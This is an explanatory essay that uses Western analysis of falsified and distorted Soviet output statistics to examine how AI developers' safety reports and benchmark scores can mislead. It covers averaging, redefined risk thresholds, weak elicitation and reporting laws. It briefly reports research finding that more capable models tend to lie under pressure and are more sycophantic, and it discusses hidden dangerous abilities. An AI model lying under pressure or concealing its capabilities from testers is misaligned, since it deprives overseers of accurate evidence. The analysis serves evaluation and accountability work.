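# Checking AI developers' safety reports: the precedent of falsified Soviet statistics

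## How Soviet factories reported output and how AI developers report safety

Companies that build the most capable AI models, called frontier models, publish their own accounts of how dangerous those models are. Before releasing a model, staff test what it can do and how well its safeguards work. The company then describes the tests and results in a system card, a document published with the model. Governments, customers and investors mostly have to rely on the system card because few of them can see the data behind it.

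The Soviet Union is an older, much-studied case of the same difficulty. From the late 1920s the state planned its economy using factories' own output figures, and managers' bonuses depended on those figures. Western economists, intelligence analysts and later historians spent decades working out how far to believe them. Most Western specialists found many physical series (records of output in natural units such as tons or kilowatt-hours) usable, and rejected the popular view that Moscow simply made its statistics up. They traced much of the exaggeration to definitions, omissions, and the prices statisticians used to combine unlike goods into a single aggregate index.

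In managed reporting, the needs of a reporter's superiors, funders or regulators shape what the report contains, with or without outright lies. Soviet output figures fit this definition. AI developers have reasons to shade their safety results, but whether they do is an open question.

### From the factory floor to the published total

A Soviet steel plant's output figure began as a quota. Gosplan, the state planning commission, set targets, and the ministry in charge of the plant assigned it a share. Planners could set targets for steel, coal, oil and electricity in tons or kilowatt-hours, but most enterprises made too many different things for that. *Prices, Planners, and Producers* (Harrison, 1998) explains from the Soviet archives that planners could track the physical output of only a few basic products. They therefore added up the rest in rubles and set many quotas as a gross value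 of output.

Soviet factories filled in a standard form at the end of each month. The Central Statistical Administration designed the form and wrote the instructions. It also forbade other offices to send out their own questionnaires, but never managed to enforce the ban. According to *Some Characteristics of the Statistical System* (Grossman, 1960), factories had to submit output figures within a few days and a fuller report within 15 days of the end of the month or quarter, and the definitive annual report by January 25. All but the smallest enterprises reported continuously, and periodic censuses covered the rest.

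Plants and the authorities above them had to send these reports to the statistical office, which compiled regional and national totals. The office usually published results three to four weeks after a period closed. The report for 1958 appeared on January 16, 1959, nine days before the plants' annual reports were due. Grossman could not find out how the office did this and presumed that it estimated the figures for some of the missing reports.

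For about twenty years before 1956, the Soviet government published almost no statistics. Allen recalls in *The Validity of Soviet Economic Statistics*, a formerly secret CIA study, that even samovar production was a state secret. The government began publishing statistical handbooks in 1956, but they were still thin by American standards.

### Why managers shaded the figures and planners wanted them true

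A plant's director did not control its books alone. The chief accountant had a legal duty to refuse orders to falsify them, and the head of quality control could go to prison for passing substandard goods. The Party secretary was paid by the Party, not the plant, and a secret police officer kept files on key staff. The State Bank handled nearly all the plant's payments and checked them against the plan.

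According to Allen, a successful director could "borrow" one percent of next month's output to reach this month's target and expect no objection from these watchdogs, provided that the plant subtracted that amount the following month. A director who kept falling behind could expect one of the watchdogs to report the scandal and take the credit.

Plants had reason to borrow one percent because missing the plan automatically lost them their bonuses and could bring a police investigation. Harrison describes five ways in which producers improved their reward for a given effort. They could lie about output, meet the quota while neglecting everything it did not measure, complain that the target was impossible, conceal spare capacity, or deliberately underperform so that planners would expect less next time. The last three made a plant look weaker than it was, so an outsider could not assume that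 every Soviet distortion overstated performance.

If a factory reported steel it had not made, the factory due to receive that steel would notice. The first factory therefore had to offer the second something to keep quiet, and the bigger the lie, the more it had to offer. The state also punished small lies harshly when it found them.

The Soviet state needed accurate output figures because its planners distributed materials by order, not by price. In 1959 the centre still allocated 700 to 800 commodities this way. If a plant reported a thousand tons of steel that did not exist, a machine works could be left waiting for steel that never came. Allen concluded from this need, and from the accounts of hundreds of refugees, that only marginal and intermittent manipulation escaped punishment, too little to make the production figures unusable for analysts.

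Grossman was less comfortable with the statistics. He listed six purposes for them, including planning, allocating materials, checking plan fulfilment and handing out rewards and penalties, and noted that the same data served several of these at once. National output figures were in a sense "largely declared by parties who have a vested interest in them", which he thought was perhaps the system's greatest defect. The two assessments are compatible, since managers had a reason to distort their figures but penalties and inspections limited how far they could go.

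The statistical office also had a conflict of interest after 1930, when the government dissolved it into Gosplan. Its numbers showed whether the planners had done their job, and the planners now compiled those numbers themselves. The government did not completely separate the two until August 1948.

### From a model test to a system card

An AI safety result also begins with a target of sorts. A developer's safety framework is its written policy on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. It sets thresholds, such as the level of skill in biology at which a model could give real help to someone making a weapon. Employees choose or build a test for that ability, run the model through it and score the answers. The score depends heavily on elicitation, the effort testers put into bringing out everything a model can do, so a low score may reflect a weak model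 or a half-hearted test.

The company compares the score with its threshold and decides whether the safeguards are sufficient and whether to release the model. It includes a summary in the system card. Some developers also publish periodic risk reports, in which they present arguments and evidence about how much danger their models pose.

Soviet plants reported their output on forms that somebody else had designed, while AI developers make the choices at almost every step of safety testing. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that this testing involves taking positions on what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and that no rule compels companies to disclose these positions as decisions.

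The developer's own staff see the raw scores and transcripts, while external evaluators, the outside organisations that test its models or review its safety claims, see what their contracts allow. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers usually grant access to non-public information through one-off contracts whose terms are rarely public, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Readers can seldom tell the exact conditions of a test, or whether anyone softened or withheld a bad result. Several contributors to the paper work for organisations that assess AI companies, and so have a stake in the demand for audits. Their description of the contracts still shows that outsiders cannot rule out softening, though not that it happens.

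Outsiders usually can't tell who edited the text either. The European Union has begun to address this with its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show how they meet their legal duties. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that signatories must assign four responsibilities inside the company: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. They must also give the people who hold these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power. But all of these people may work for the company whose model is under review.

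Readers of a system card hope for different findings. Customers want a capable product that will not harm them or leak their data. Investors want the product released, and a finding of dangerous ability can delay the release or make it more expensive. Regulators want early warning of trouble, but a file that shows every duty fulfilled also makes their work easier. Developers write with regulators in mind. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that OpenAI set out how its safety practices matched the EU code just before enforcement began.

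Some of the sharpest warnings have come from AI companies' own employees, even though their pay and reputations rise with the company. In June 2024 a group of current and former OpenAI employees published an open letter, quoted in a California Assembly analysis, saying that AI companies have "financial incentives to avoid effective oversight".

AI developers also have reasons not to understate a model's dangerous abilities. A test showing that a model can break into computer networks worries regulators but impresses buyers of security software. Like Soviet planners, developers need accurate results for their own purposes, because engineers cannot build a safeguard against an ability nobody has measured.

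### Reporting duties in force in December 2026

Three American states have passed laws on frontier-model safety reporting, but only California's is in force. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) took effect on January 1, 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. With each new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, which they can do in a system card. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident,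 to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage.

Other reports go to the state and are not published. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, they must report it to an appropriate authority within 24 hours. A theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, does not by itself count as a critical safety incident unless it results in death or injury.

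SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. Developers may redact text to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the original for five years. The company still picks the test and writes the summary. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) and a group led by Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace describe the approach as trusting companies to design their own practices and disclose the evidence, while giving government bodies the power to verify it.

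New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* page. Its final wording, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), closely follows California's law but shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours and lets a state office add reporting requirements. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Neither state's law specifies who inside the company must see the raw results before the company releases the summary.

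Illinois's law takes effect on the same day as New York's, but its framework and audit duties for large developers do not begin until January 1, 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). A federal executive order has set up a regime for frontier models that Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes as voluntary.

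Since August 2, 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required providers of the most advanced models to notify the European Commission of those models and to assess and reduce their systemic risks. The code is optional, but most of the relevant providers have signed it as their way of complying. The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

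Enforcement began a year later, on August 2, 2026. The Commission's AI Office can now demand documents, obtain access to models for its own evaluations and order corrective measures. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026). Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests on August 24. On paper, the office's powers are the closest in any of these regimes to the Soviet inspectors' right to inspect factories' books.

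### How an honest number can mislead

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it is used as a target. Both Soviet factories and the office that collected their reports are textbook examples. Grossman notes that the statistical authorities found it easier to judge a report by its promptness than by its accuracy. Plants therefore hurried, and the haste and volume of reporting lowered the quality of the figures.

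An AI developer could have the same problem without being dishonest. Suppose a company is allowed to release a model once it refuses 99 percent of a fixed list of dangerous requests. Engineers can reach 99 percent by training the model on requests like those on the list, but the score then becomes a poorer guide to how the model will respond to requests that nobody thought to include.

Goodhart's law explains why figures go wrong, but not how. They can give a false picture through invention, redefinition, weighting or omission. Invention means reporting something that did not happen. Soviet managers did this through *pripiski*, or plan fraud, adding fictitious output to a report so that the plant appeared to meet its target. The AI equivalent would be reporting a score from a test that nobody ran.

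Redefining a statistic changes what it counts. For 1933 to 1954, Soviet officials reported grain output as the crop standing in the field, which is larger than the amount harvested. They did not hide the change, but some careless Western writers still compared the figures with Western harvests. A developer that raised its threshold for a "high-risk" model could report fewer high-risk models without changing any test results.

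A total that combines unlike things depends on how each is weighted. Soviet statisticians valued output at the "unchanged prices of 1926/27", although a growing share of the products had not existed in that year and needed invented prices. Producers pushed those prices up, which added to hidden inflation, price increases that an official index counts as growth in real output. Measured in these prices, industrial production grew more than elevenfold between 1928 and 1950. Safety scores can have the same weakness, because a model that passes 95 easy tests and fails the five that matter most still averages 95 percent if every test counts equally.

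Allen observes that Soviet officials did not need to falsify data to keep the West uninformed, because they could withhold it. An AI developer can likewise leave out a test, a model that it uses only internally, or the conditions under which a result holds. Readers can see a redaction made under SB 53, but they see no sign of a test that the company never mentions.

An auditor who compares a report with the underlying records can catch invented figures, but may well approve a report that misleads through redefinition, weighting or omission, because its figures all match the records. Outsiders therefore use triangulation, which means testing a claim against several sources whose errors have different causes. If one check misses a false claim one time in five, another misses it one time in four, and their errors are independent, both miss it only one time in twenty. If both go wrong for the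 same reason, the second check may add nothing, and the false claim still gets through one time in five. An external evaluator who uses the developer's test questions, settings and definition of success shares the developer's sources of error, so the evaluation may add nothing even if the evaluator is financially independent.

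## How figures mislead without being invented

The official Soviet growth figure would have been far too high even if every factory had counted its output honestly, in large part because of hidden inflation. Decades before the archives opened, Western economists worked out how this inflation arose, and the archives later confirmed their account.

### Hidden inflation, step by step

Planners used the "unchanged prices of 1926/27" to stop factories from meeting a ruble target by charging more for the same goods. This worked reasonably well for goods on sale that year, but factories had to invent prices for anything newer.

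According to Harrison's *Soviet Industrial Production, 1928 to 1955* (2000), factories followed a rule that a new product entered the index at its price when mass production began, or at its average price over the first three months. That price was high because early output was small and each unit carried a large share of the overheads. Inflation raised it further. Between 1928 and 1937 the overall price level rose at least threefold, or more than fivefold on another choice of weights. The "1926/27" price of a new machine therefore included both the high unit cost of early production and several years of inflation.

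As output of the new machine grew, it became cheaper to make, but its price in the index did not change. The factory could meet its ruble target with less work by making more of the new machines and less of the old product.

An example with made-up numbers separates the two effects. In the base year, industry makes 100 units of product A at 1 ruble each. Some years later, after the general price level has doubled, a factory introduces product B at 6 rubles. By the final year, industry makes 100 units of A and 50 of B. Product A now sells for 2 rubles, and mass production has cut the price of B to 4 rubles.

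| Method | Price of A | Price of B | Base-year output | Final-year output | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official: B at its entry price | 1 | 6 | 100 | 400 | 400 |
| General inflation removed from B's entry price | 1 | 3 | 100 | 250 | 250 |
| Final-year prices throughout | 2 | 4 | 200 | 400 | 200 |

The official index shows a fourfold rise, from 100 to 400. Halving B's entry price to undo the general inflation cuts the index to 250. Using final-year prices, at which one B is worth two of A, cuts it to 200. So although every unit in the example exists, 150 points of the official figure come from general inflation and another 50 from the high cost of the pilot run.

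The lowest answer is not necessarily the right one. In theory, B should enter at the lowest base-year price at which nobody would have bought it, but nobody can observe that price. If it was 6 rubles or more, the official method did not overvalue B. Harrison therefore compares the Soviet index with a chained index, which Soviet statisticians could have compiled. A chained index updates its weights at regular intervals. In this example, updating the weights once, when B appears, gives an index of 250. Further updates as B became cheaper would lower that figure.

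The archives contain direct evidence of this process. Harrison cites an official comparison from 1934, in which the "unchanged" prices of Soviet metal products were about one and a half times American prices of 1926/27. For new products they were four to five times import prices, or more. Farm machinery, which was already in settled mass production, cost only 1.2 to 1.3 times as much as imports. By 1935 the "unchanged" prices had practically become current ones in heavy industry, where output valued at them came to 98 percent of its value at current wholesale prices. The figure for the food industry, which introduced few new products, was 40 percent.

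Using independent growth estimates, Harrison put hidden inflation in industry as a whole at 150 to 200 percent between 1928 and 1955, meaning that the supposedly unchanged prices had risen to two and a half to three times their 1928 level.

Oddly, he found none before 1937 in machinery, the sector with the most new products. The official index showed machinery output growing tenfold between 1928 and 1937, while the best independent estimate was thirteenfold. Machinery prices had fallen over those years, so new machines did not enter the index at inflated prices. Weapons prices also fell during the Second World War, by more than half between 1941 and 1943. New models therefore entered the index at low prices, and the official series understated the growth of arms production. A forger is unlikely to have understated the Soviet war effort, which is one good reason to attribute the error to the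 method rather than to deliberate falsification.

Total industrial output was greatly exaggerated, even though the machinery index was roughly right, because the fastest-growing sector had the most excessive weight. Consumer goods had become much more expensive since 1926/27, but the overall index still valued the old ones at 1926/27 prices, so they counted for too little and machinery for too much. In 1937 heavy industry, defence and machine-building made up 50 percent of industrial output in plan prices but only 35 percent in factory wholesale prices.

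Other features of the official index distorted growth without any false reports. The figures for early years left out small workshops, so when a factory replaced a village craftsman, statisticians counted the factory's output as new without subtracting the craftsman's. They also added up the gross output of every plant, so they counted steel once at the steelworks and again in the tractors made from it. Double-counting could push measured growth up or down, depending on how many stages production went through.

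### Why planners could not correct the prices

In 1938 the chairman and secretary of the commission in charge of the 1926/27 prices told the head of the Soviet statistical office that many people thought the system obsolete. They cited the machine-building ministry, whose planners believed that the prices gave "a false impression" of changes in output and of plan fulfilment.

The number of prices was one obstacle. In 1934 the authorities in Moscow approved more than 39,000, including about 17,000 for machinery. The factories knew what their products cost to make, but the small, underfunded commission mostly did not.

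A 1935 reform tried to remove general inflation from the prices of new products. A factory had to find a similar product it already made, divide that product's current price by its "1926/27" price, and then divide the new product's price by the resulting ratio. In the example above, a factory that compared B with A would have halved B's price to 3 rubles, and the index would have fallen from 400 to 250.

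But the factory chose the comparison product. Harrison explains that nothing stopped it from picking one introduced in 1934, whose "1926/27" price was really a 1934 price. Such a product seemed to have had hardly any inflation, so B's price could stay close to 6 rubles and the index close to 400. The factory could then use B as the comparison for the next new product.

Correcting prices already in the index was harder still, because the government did not allow officials to downgrade published results. The commission worked under a rule that a ministry's total output in revised prices should not normally differ by more than 1 percent from its total in the old ones. The rule also stopped ministries from using the reform to raise prices across the board. Some Western scholars later suspected them of doing this, but Harrison checked samples of products before and after the reform and found no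 significant rise.

The same rule protected every inflated price already in the index. Cutting the price of an overvalued machine would lower the ministry's total and the results the government had already announced. Officials were able to reduce furniture prices only because they were raising timber and plywood prices at the same time. In 1937 the commission ordered a cut in the price of leather footwear, but the ministry reversed the order because its total would have fallen too far, and the commission gave way. According to an internal review the following year, officials had not tried to lower the general level of prices. Doing so would have forced them to revise published figures for industrial output.

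Statisticians who had nothing to do with the original error therefore had to preserve it. The planning chief, N. A. Voznesenskii, dropped the 1926/27 prices after the war, and planners used current wholesale prices from 1949. He lost his post that March, and the authorities later arrested and executed him, for reasons historians still debate. By 1953 planners were again using "unchanged" prices, this time those of 1952. The old growth rates could not be criticized until 1987, when the Soviet writers Khanin and Seliunin attacked them in print.

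### A larger definition of the grain harvest

Changing what a figure counts can be a simpler way to exaggerate it than hidden inflation. Soviet grain figures for 1933 to 1954, for example, measured the "biological yield", the crop standing in the field, rather than the "barn yield" that farms brought in. They therefore included grain that rotted, spilled or disappeared on the way to the barn.

The switch made Soviet farming look better in comparisons with Western harvests, and it also distorted comparisons over time. Anyone who compared Soviet harvests from before and after the switch mistook the change of definition for extra grain.

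Allen says that Soviet officials made no secret of the change, but Harrison (1997), in the preliminary draft *Soviet industrial production, 1928–1950*, calls it unacknowledged and secret. Officials may have made the change quietly and let it become known later, which would fit both accounts, but neither author says this happened.

If Allen is right, disclosure did not protect the Western writers who took the figures at face value. They would have had to find the explanation, understand it and adjust the numbers themselves. This was difficult because, as Allen notes, Soviet publications often left terms undefined, and analysts had to work out the meanings by laborious cross-checking. Still, a new definition is easier to correct for than hidden inflation. If figures under the old and new definitions are available for the same few years, a reader can estimate the usual gap between them and adjust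 the rest of the series. To remove hidden inflation, analysts had to build a new index from samples of products, 191 of them in the most elaborate study of machinery.

### AI safety averages and what goes into them

AI safety scores can mislead in similar ways. Researchers have measured some of these problems directly, but others are only possibilities, not findings about any developer.

An average over a changing set of tests is the closest parallel to hidden inflation. Suppose a model scores 60 on a developer's only safety test. The developer then adds two easy tests, and the next model scores 60 on the original test and 98 on each new one. Its average is (60 + 98 + 98) / 3, or about 85. A chart of average safety scores would rise from 60 to about 85, although the new model did no better on the one test that both models took. Every score is accurate, but the new tests raise the average,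 much as new Soviet machines, introduced at high prices, raised the output figures.

The remedy is to compare the models only on the test they share, or to run the old model on the new tests too. If the old model also scores 98 on both new tests, its average is also 85 and there is no improvement.

The arithmetic shows that this could happen, not that a developer has done it. As with Soviet weapons, a faulty method need not favour the people who use it. Issues in Science and Technology's *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* describes harder questions as part of the standard response to worn-out tests, and harder questions can lower the average of a model that has improved.

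Some published safety scores average the results of unlike tests. HELM Safety, a public set of five benchmarks (standard tests with fixed questions and scoring rules), reports a single mean. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) says that people commonly read this mean as a measure of how safe a model is. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analysed the results of 134 models on eight safety benchmarks and found that the benchmarks measured three separate traits, which a single mean can conceal.

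One of these traits was how strictly a model refuses requests. Models that did well on HarmBench also tended to do well on SORRY-Bench, with a correlation of 0.89 (a perfect match would be 1). The same models tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard (correlations between -0.67 and -0.77), which tests whether a model wrongly refuses harmless requests. Even if every test counts equally, averaging two tests like HarmBench with one like OR-Bench-Hard will probably make a stricter model look safer, and reversing the proportions could make the same model look worse.

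A single test can have a similar fault in its scoring rule. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examines R-Judge, which asks a model to decide whether records of an AI agent's actions are safe or unsafe. The headline score, F1, combines the proportion of unsafe records the model catches with the proportion of its "unsafe" verdicts that are correct. Of the 571 records, 52.7 percent are unsafe, so a program that always answered "unsafe" would catch every unsafe one and be right 52.7 percent of the time. Its F1 score would be 2 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527), or 0.690.

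That F1 score is higher than those of five of the 21 real models Wang and colleagues tested, although all five could tell safe from unsafe records to some extent. On balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to recognising safe and unsafe records, the same program scores 0.5, no better than tossing a coin. Anyone who publishes only the F1 score is reporting a correct number that a program with no judgement could nearly match or beat.

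### Safety tests that mostly track general ability

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) documented a more widespread problem. The title refers to presenting a gain in a model's general abilities as a gain in safety. Ren and colleagues suspected that many safety benchmarks rewarded models simply for being more capable.

The researchers first gave each model a general ability score. This score was the single combination of results, from a dozen tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, on which the models differed most. It captured about 71 percent of the variation among the 26 chat models in the study. The researchers then ranked the models by this score and by each safety benchmark, and measured how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100 percent would mean that a safety benchmark ranked the models in the same order as general ability did.

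Ordinary ability tests correlated with one another at 67.5 percent on average, so a safety test that correlated with them that strongly was hardly distinct from them. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 40 percent as low. In the table, a higher safety score always means a safer model, so a negative correlation means that more capable models tended to score worse on safety.

| Benchmark | Intended subject | Correlation with general ability |
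|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday morality | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| BBQ, questions with a clear answer | Comparison for the bias test | 76.8% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Social bias | -37.3% |
| TAP | Resisting attempts to get round safeguards | -42.8% |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | -66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | -87.5% |

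Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks in the study were closely tied to models' general ability. On some of the others, more capable models did worse. So a developer could report that a larger model scored higher on ETHICS and TruthfulQA without having done any safety work on it, even if the model was also more sycophantic and knew more about biological weapons.

BBQ's designers included the questions with a clear answer only as a comparison for the ambiguous ones, which test for bias. Ren and colleagues also report that Google DeepMind used results on the clear questions as a safety measure. They call this a mistake and do not show that anyone meant to mislead.

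The improvement is usually real, as were the new machines that Soviet factories built. A model that repeats fewer misconceptions is more useful and in some settings safer. But readers are misled if they credit the company's safety work with a gain that came from making the model bigger, or assume that other dangers have shrunk as well.

A better formula can sometimes separate a model's calibration, which is how well its stated confidence matches how often it is right, from its accuracy. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, is the sum of two terms. One is the calibration error. The other depends on how uncertain the answers are, and it shrinks as a model becomes very accurate. Across chat models, the whole Brier score had a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy, while a measure based on the calibration error alone had a 20.1 percent correlation. Dropping the second term is much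 like taking general inflation out of a Soviet price.

The models in that study are now old, but later work has found related problems. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) ranked 53 models on 56 benchmarks. The ranking on BBQ accuracy was closer to the rankings on reasoning tests than to those on other tests of bias. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result in recent commercial model releases, so the scores they report for bias may instead measure reasoning.

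Desai and colleagues also found that benchmarks with the same safety label often ranked models quite differently. A reader can therefore learn little from the label about what a model did well. This does not prove that any of the tests is bad, since their designers may reasonably understand a word such as "bias" in different ways.

Wang and colleagues also warn about the correlations themselves. On R-Judge, balanced accuracy correlated fairly strongly (0.71) with MMLU, a test of general knowledge. When they scored R-Judge only on how many safe records a model recognised as safe, the correlation was 0.16. An early version of that second figure, based on nine models, was 0.85. Someone could therefore accuse a benchmark of safetywashing, or clear it, based on a few models or a particular scoring rule.

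Researchers can also design a safety test so that ability alone does not raise the score. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measures honesty separately from accuracy by checking whether a model lies under pressure. Among 27 models, those trained with more computing power were more accurate but tended to be less honest (the correlation between computing power and honesty was -59.9 percent). TruthfulQA does not separate honesty from accuracy, so the more accurate models would probably have scored as more truthful.

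### Weak elicitation and redefined thresholds

Soviet managers sometimes hid what their factories could do so that planners would expect less of them. Weak elicitation can similarly hide a model's dangerous abilities. If testers give the model poor instructions, few tools or too little time, it scores lower and looks safer.

The number of attempts alone can make the same model look more or less dangerous. Suppose a model breaks into a test network on 10 percent of its attempts. If it gets ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 - 0.9^10, or about 65 percent. A company could truthfully report either number, but someone worried about an attacker who can keep trying needs the second.

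Scoring rules can make weak elicitation hard to notice. AgentHarm, another benchmark that Wang and colleagues examined, tests whether an AI agent will carry out harmful tasks. The safety score they calculated from it depends on how much of each task the agent completes. Refusals are recorded separately and don't affect the score, so an agent that tries to help a criminal and fails can look as safe as one that declines. The small model Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm score of the 18 models they compared. It was also the worst at recognising safe records in R-Judge, calling nearly all of them unsafe. Its AgentHarm score alone is not enough to determine whether the result reflects caution, incompetence or both.

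Outsiders usually lack the information to judge how hard the testers tried. *EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 100,000 published test results for AI models, including results unrelated to safety, and grouped them into some 50,000 combinations of model, benchmark and scoring method. In 96.5 percent of these combinations, the record lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For tests of AI agents, every record lacked the evaluation plan and the limits on the run, which include the kind of information that would reveal a weak effort to draw out a model's abilities.

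Developers' own reports gave the fewest details of how tests were run. Reuel and colleagues had results from both the developer and an outsider for 180 pairs of model and benchmark. On average, the outsiders' records contained 16.6 percent of the basic settings, while the developers' contained none. Some of these gaps may have arisen when the researchers or their sources converted results into a common format. The missing settings are well documented, but they show only that readers often could not tell whether a developer had tested its model half-heartedly.

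A developer could also redefine its thresholds. This would be the closest parallel to the biological yield, which let Soviet officials report more grain by widening what they counted. Suppose, in another invented example, that a company treats a model as high-risk if it scores 50 or more on a test of dangerous knowledge, then raises the threshold to 70. A model that scores 60 would no longer count as high-risk, so the company could report fewer high-risk models although the model itself has not changed.

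A company can have good reasons to change a risk threshold, such as evidence that the old one was too cautious or a new test with a different scale. If the company announces the change, readers can apply both thresholds to see what difference it makes, but they need the score to do this, not just the label "not high-risk". To find unannounced changes, readers have to compare successive versions of the company's safety framework.

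Outside definitions would make such changes easier to spot, but many safety tests do not use them. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) found that only 79 of the benchmarks it reviewed, or 38 percent, explicitly based their definitions or measures on an established framework, a regulation or a social standard. For the rest, a reader has less evidence for judging whether a new definition is better or merely more convenient.

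Like the Soviet price commission, an AI company could also find a fault in a test and leave the flattering score in place. OpenAI, by contrast, disclosed in its GPT-4 technical report that material from several standard benchmarks had accidentally got into the model's training data, according to Issues in Science and Technology. The disclosure gave readers a reason to trust some of the company's own published scores less.

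## Evidence from physical quantities

Western economists avoided the distortion from inflated prices by using physical output figures, such as tons of steel, which do not depend on the prices factories set. They combined these figures into a new index, using better weights than Soviet prices. Most of the serious independent estimates of Soviet industrial growth use this method. However, the physical figures came from the same government whose totals the economists distrusted.

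### How to rebuild an index

The researcher first chooses products with a continuous record in physical units and divides each one's later output by its earlier output. The researcher then multiplies each ratio by the product's share of total output in a chosen year and adds up the results. For example, an economy might make only steel and cloth, with steel output tripling and cloth output rising by half. If steel made up 40 percent of output at the start, the index is 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1.5, or 2.1. If a different set of prices puts steel's share at 60 percent, the index is 2.4 for the same quantities of steel and cloth.

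Valuing output at an early year's prices usually gives a higher growth figure than using a later year's. The goods whose output grows fastest tend to become cheaper, so early prices give them more weight. Economists call this the Gerschenkron effect. In Warren Nutter's index of Soviet civilian industry, output rose 6.8-fold between 1928 and 1955 at 1928 prices but only 4.6-fold at 1955 prices. Both figures are valid, and a common compromise, the Fisher index, is the square root of their product, here 5.6.

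The CIA's *Comparing Planned and Actual Growth of Industrial Output in Centrally Planned Economies* (1980) describes a more elaborate version. Analysts valued each product series at July 1967 prices and grouped the products into sectors. They then combined the sectors into branches, and the branches into a total, weighting each by value added, which is the value an industry adds to the materials it buys. This kept them from counting the steel in a tractor twice. Using value added instead of gross output mattered most for industries that process a lot of bought-in material. In 1972, processed food made up 23 percent of Soviet industry by gross output but only 11 percent by value added.

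The CIA's rebuilt index grew about one to two percentage points a year more slowly than the official one. Compounding the annual growth rates over the 1960s gives a rise of 126 percent in the official index and 89 percent in the CIA's. The gap also varied by industry. From 1966 to 1970, machinery output grew 11.7 percent a year in the official index, about twice as fast as iron and steel at 5.7 percent. In the CIA index, the figures were 7.0 and 5.0 percent.

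The CIA could not find usable physical series for parts of the machinery, chemicals, paper, consumer durables and light industry branches. It used official ruble figures instead, which probably left some inflation in its own index. Having both kinds of series within the same branch also let analysts compare them. For machinery and other equipment used by producers, the ruble series grew about four percentage points a year faster than the physical series. Some of that difference may have reflected real growth, because the ruble series covered new and fast-growing products such as computers, while the physical series could miss improvements in quality.

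### Targets missed and totals met

Data on physical output could reveal a problem even before anyone had rebuilt an index. Planners set most of their targets in physical units, so planned growth was fairly free of hidden inflation. When two researchers recalculated the planned growth of industry for 1971 to 1975 from the targets for individual products, they got 7.9 percent a year, against a published figure of 8.0. But the government reported results for industry as a whole in rubles, and by that measure industry officially missed its annual target in only four years between 1960 and 1979.

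In 1977, a year with unusually detailed figures, industry officially grew by 5.7 percent, just above the planned 5.6 percent, but more than two-thirds of the products with published results missed their targets. For the 1966 to 1970 plan, Grossman found that only four of 37 key products reached their targets, and officials measured two of those four in rubles. The typical product reached 83 percent of its target, yet the government announced that industry as a whole had grown by the planned 50 percent.

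Both totals could be right only if the products missing from the samples had done extremely well. The CIA thought this very unlikely, since the government often left out its worst production figures. This check needed only published Soviet data. It worked because Soviet officials published the detailed results as well as the total, and the two were calculated by different methods.

### What each economist counted

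Naum Jasny, an émigré economist, tried to recover the real prices of 1926/27 by following identical models of a product from year to year. Colin Clark valued Soviet output at international prices. Donald Hodgman weighted industries by their wage costs in 1934 and represented all machinery by just 23 products. Nutter used 38 series for machinery and another 50 for miscellaneous equipment. Norman Kaplan and Richard Moorsteen used 1950 prices and drew on Moorsteen's study of machinery, which covered 191 products.

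The table shows their results for industrial output as multiples of the 1928 level, using figures collected by Harrison. Some cover only civilian industry.

| Estimate | Weights | 1937 | 1950 | 1955 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official | 1926/27 prices until 1950 | 4.5 | 11.2 | 20.7 |
| Clark (civilian) | International prices | 3.1 | | |
| Jasny | "Real" 1926/27 prices | 2.9 | 4.7 | |
| Hodgman (civilian) | 1934 wage costs | 3.7 | 6.5 | |
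| Seton (civilian) | Weights from a comparison of countries | 3.8 | 7.3 | 12.1 |
| Kaplan and Moorsteen (civilian) | 1950 prices | 2.5 | 3.7 | 5.8 |
| Nutter | 1928 prices, then 1955 prices | 2.8 | 3.9 | 6.1 |
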